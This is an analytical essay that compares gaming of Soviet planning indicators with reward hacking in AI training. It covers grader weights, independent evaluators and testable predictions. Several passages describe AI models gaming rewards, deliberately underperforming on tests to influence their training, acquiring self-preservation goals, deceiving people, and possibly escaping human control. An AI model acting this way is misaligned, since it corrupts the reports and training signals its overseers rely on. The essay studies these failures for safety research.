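The planners' task was also harder because their leaders had not fully decided what they wanted. In *Soviet Planning Archives*, Markevich and Gregory (2003) found from official files of the 1930s that the Politburo usually set only broad totals, such as the output of heavy industry, and left most individual products to specialists, largely at Gosplan. An AI developer may be vague about what makes a good answer, but can choose a test task with a clear true objective, as Osei did with dirt delivered to a bin.

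There is also little doubt that managers and agents respond to rewards. *Reward Hacking at the 1937 World's Fair*, a 2026 forum post, reports that many people go further and consider the Soviets "history's greatest reward hackers". Its main example is the grand Soviet pavilion in Paris, which impressed visitors more than the Soviet economy warranted. One commenter wanted to reserve the term for cases like the boat race, where an observer can point to a score that the agent pushed very high. A factory that piled up half-made goods to reach its output target fits that standard much better than the pavilion does.

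### Did the extra indicators cause the trouble?

The claim that adding indicators moved gaming elsewhere is harder to establish. Planners first tried some changes, such as calculating net output, at a few enterprises, but none of the accounts compares those enterprises with similar ones that kept the old indicators. Powerless buyers, administered prices and shortages could each explain much of what went wrong.

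Kosygin's sales indicator, for example, might have worked much better if the buyers Kushnirsky describes, who accepted almost any terms, could have gone elsewhere.

Weapons provide a rough test, because the Soviet defence ministry was a stronger buyer than most. Markevich and Harrison (2006), in *Quality, experience, and monopoly*, describe how under Stalin it evaluated weapons before buying them and was reluctant to buy. *Quantity Versus Quality in the Soviet Market for Weapons* adds that arms factories typically used their power over the ministry to skimp on quality. The ministry responded by posting agents throughout the industry who could reject substandard goods. Quality recovered, though with a trade-off. Markevich and Harrison point out that the ministry still had to compromise because it had no other supplier.

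This suggests that a buyer who could refuse goods made a difference, even in a planned economy. It is also an example of an added check that worked. But Stalin watched the arms industry closely, so the inspectors may not be the only reason.

Prices are part of the reason planners didn't replace all their indicators with profit. In a competitive market, profit reflects many things at once. A factory that wastes steel has higher costs, and one that makes ugly coats has to sell them cheaply. But Soviet profits depended on prices that officials set. In 1967 they raised the average price of coal by 80 per cent and that of electricity by 25 per cent. Suppose a mine spent 9 million rubles a year producing coal that sold for 10 million. After an 80 per cent price rise, the same coal would sell for 18 million. If the mine's costs stayed the same, its profit would rise from 1 million to 9 million rubles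 without any improvement in its work.

Planners therefore distrusted profit as a single measure and kept imposing direct controls. Kushnirsky says this is why the number of indicators affecting bonuses grew. If he is right, poor results led planners to add indicators, so the correlation between the two doesn't show that the indicators caused the poor results.

Kushnirsky also criticised Soviet economists who thought the main problem was finding the right criterion. He believed they had misread mathematical models of the best use of resources. Those models assumed conditions that did not hold in the Soviet economy: people who used resources took a matching risk, markets showed real demand, and prices reflected consumers' preferences.

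A lot of waste built up in construction without a new indicator. The 1965 reform left the main investment targets unchanged. Official norms allowed four or five years to build most industrial enterprises, so builders should have spent 20 to 25 per cent of a project's total cost each year. In 1970 they spent only about a third of that, and at that rate a project would take roughly 12 to 15 years. The country had 35,000 projects under way, about three times as many as it had planned capacity for. Kushnirsky blamed this on the fact that the people who started projects faced no risk at all.

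Shortages made it even harder to tell gaming from honest failure. Enterprises learned what supplies they would get only after the planning period had begun. They then had to adjust their production, which changed what their customers could make. A factory without steel would miss its delivery target no matter which indicators planners used.

The CIA analysts of 1977, whose paper Noren reprints, thought that rewards for fulfilling a plan would distort behaviour whatever the plan measured. They believed an effective reform would have to abolish compulsory plans for enterprises, replace most rationing with markets, free most prices and base incentives on profit. If they were right, a plan with one indicator could fail as badly as a plan with five. But profit is a proxy too, and the false accounts at Wells Fargo show that managers in a market economy also game their targets.

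The planning record still supports the narrower claim that adding a flawed indicator can reward something planners don't want. The productivity target of 1973 made a tractor factory look better if it bought engines instead of building them, which would have been a bad incentive even without shortages.

### Do the same causes exist in AI?

If powerless buyers, prices or shortages caused the Soviet failures, the relevance of those failures to AI developers depends on whether training has anything similar.

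A model in training has no customers who can switch to a competitor. A grader that wrongly accepts an answer is rather like a shop that accepts a bad coat, and the model still earns its reward. People who use a finished chatbot can switch to another, but this affects the model only indirectly, by putting pressure on its developer. The closest counterpart to the defence ministry's inspectors is a separate evaluator with the power to stop a release.

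The weights in a composite reward also resemble prices set by planners. A designer who gives readability the same weight as accuracy has set an exchange rate between them, and no market will correct it. So if bad prices explain the Soviet failures, the planning record is still a warning to anyone choosing weights.

Shortages carry over less well, since a language model answering a question seldom has to wait for another model's output. The nearest equivalent is a task that the model can't complete honestly, such as summarising an article from an empty file. Allowing the model to skip that task greatly reduced gaming.

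### What developers can do that planners could not

AI developers have several advantages that could make the planning record a poor guide to AI. They can inspect the reward directly, as the distortion index in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* requires. They can also train the same starting model twice, with and without an extra objective, and compare the results on a measure that neither reward included. The accounts of Soviet planning have no such control group. Finally, developers can change a reward almost immediately. Baldo and colleagues' system looked for new exploits every five training steps, whereas Soviet planners took eight years to restore the productivity target.

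*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives a reason not to rely too heavily on testing. It argues that errors in approximation, estimation and optimisation guarantee some departure from the intended objective, however carefully people specify it. Developers also can't tell in advance how much optimisation will turn a small departure into a serious failure.

That is a good argument against assuming that a reward is safe, but a developer doesn't always need to know the breaking point in advance. They can stop training if an independent measure starts to fall. The objection is much stronger when no such measure exists or the harm takes years to appear. Being able to test a repair also doesn't ensure that anyone will. None of the 30 works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported everything needed to rule out displacement.

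Soviet managers could also bargain. Markevich and Gregory describe planning as an exchange of information and a negotiation, in which even the yearly instructions for drawing up the plan set off a new round of bargaining. Managers wanted pay, promotion and easier targets. A model in an ordinary training run doesn't negotiate its reward, so there is less reason to expect the ratchet effect.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents, like people, can bring private interests to such a relationship. It points to evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and are willing to deceive people or other agents. The paper therefore recommends studying them with the economics of hidden information and conflicting goals. A model that deliberately did badly on a test to influence its later training would be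 behaving much like a manager who hid spare capacity. But models can exploit a flawed reward without any such plan, so the comparison with factories doesn't depend on deliberate deception.

Another difference makes gaming more likely in AI. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* argues that Goodhart effects matter more when more power goes into optimising the proxy, which makes them especially critical for AI. Suppose an exploit turns up once in every 10,000 attempts. A manager who tried 20 new ideas a year from 1965 to 1979 would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding it. A training run that sampled 100,000 answers would almost certainly find it, and would then make it more common. The example exaggerates the gap, because managers reasoned about what to try and could copy each other. Still, a training run might find in a day a loophole that Soviet managers missed for years.

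### How far findings about people apply

Economists and AI researchers have had a similar argument about principal-agent theory, which studies how one party gets another to act on its behalf. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson rejected a prediction that AI systems would game their standards, gain influence and eventually escape human control. He thought the prediction fitted badly with the large literature on agency failures among people. He later added that anyone who thinks AI differs radically from the cases in that literature must argue for that view.

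*What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* points out that most economic models assume the employer knows every action the worker could take, which rules out unforeseen exploits. The models also rarely consider a worker who is more capable than the employer. An extensive search found only two papers in which the employer was less rational than the worker. The essay also warns that a small change in the models' assumptions can reverse their conclusions.

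Hanson replied in the comments that critics could say the same about the assumptions of any theory, and that real employers are often unaware of what their workers might do. The planning record supports his second point, since Soviet planners repeatedly failed to foresee how managers would respond. The history therefore includes a kind of ignorance that most of the models leave out. But it offers little evidence about agents far more capable than the people who set their targets, and the essay's case is strongest for those agents.

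The essay also mentions an observation by AI researcher Ben Garfinkel that suggests the Soviet case may be unusually bad. Since the Industrial Revolution, people seem to have used more proxies and optimised them harder, yet life has generally got better. Many other things improved life over that period, so the proxies may still have done harm, but the trend is a reason not to treat one famous failure as typical.

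### Predictions and how to refute them

The planning record can't support the prediction that adding objectives always leaves the total loss unchanged or makes it worse. AI experiments have already refuted that, since Baldo and colleagues' changing penalties improved answers on outside benchmarks. The record does support some narrower predictions:

| Prediction about AI | Result that would refute it |
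|---|---|
| If a model can raise an added score without doing the task, training will make that shortcut more common. | After equal training, models rewarded on the score use the shortcut no more often than models that aren't. |
| A measure becomes a worse guide to the true objective once it is part of the reward. | After long training, it predicts an outside measure of quality as well as it did when developers kept it out of the reward. |
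| An independent checker who can reject work reduces the loss more than extra criteria scored by the original grader. | Extra criteria reduce the loss just as much for the same cost. |
| Models game more when honest work can't reach the target. | Gaming is equally common whether or not the target is within reach. |

The prediction about shortcuts comes from cases such as the tractor factory's engines, and already has some support in AI. When Yao and colleagues rewarded models for mentioning visual evidence, reward hacking rose at every model size. The prediction about measures comes from Soviet output figures, which became less reliable as planners used them to judge enterprises.

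The case for independent checkers comes from the defence ministry's inspectors and is less certain because it relies on a single industry. Mahmoud and colleagues did part of the test when they kept their rubrics the same and switched to a stronger grader, which greatly reduced the loss. Completing the test would require spending the same amount on extra criteria for the weaker grader, then comparing both trained models using judges not used in either reward.
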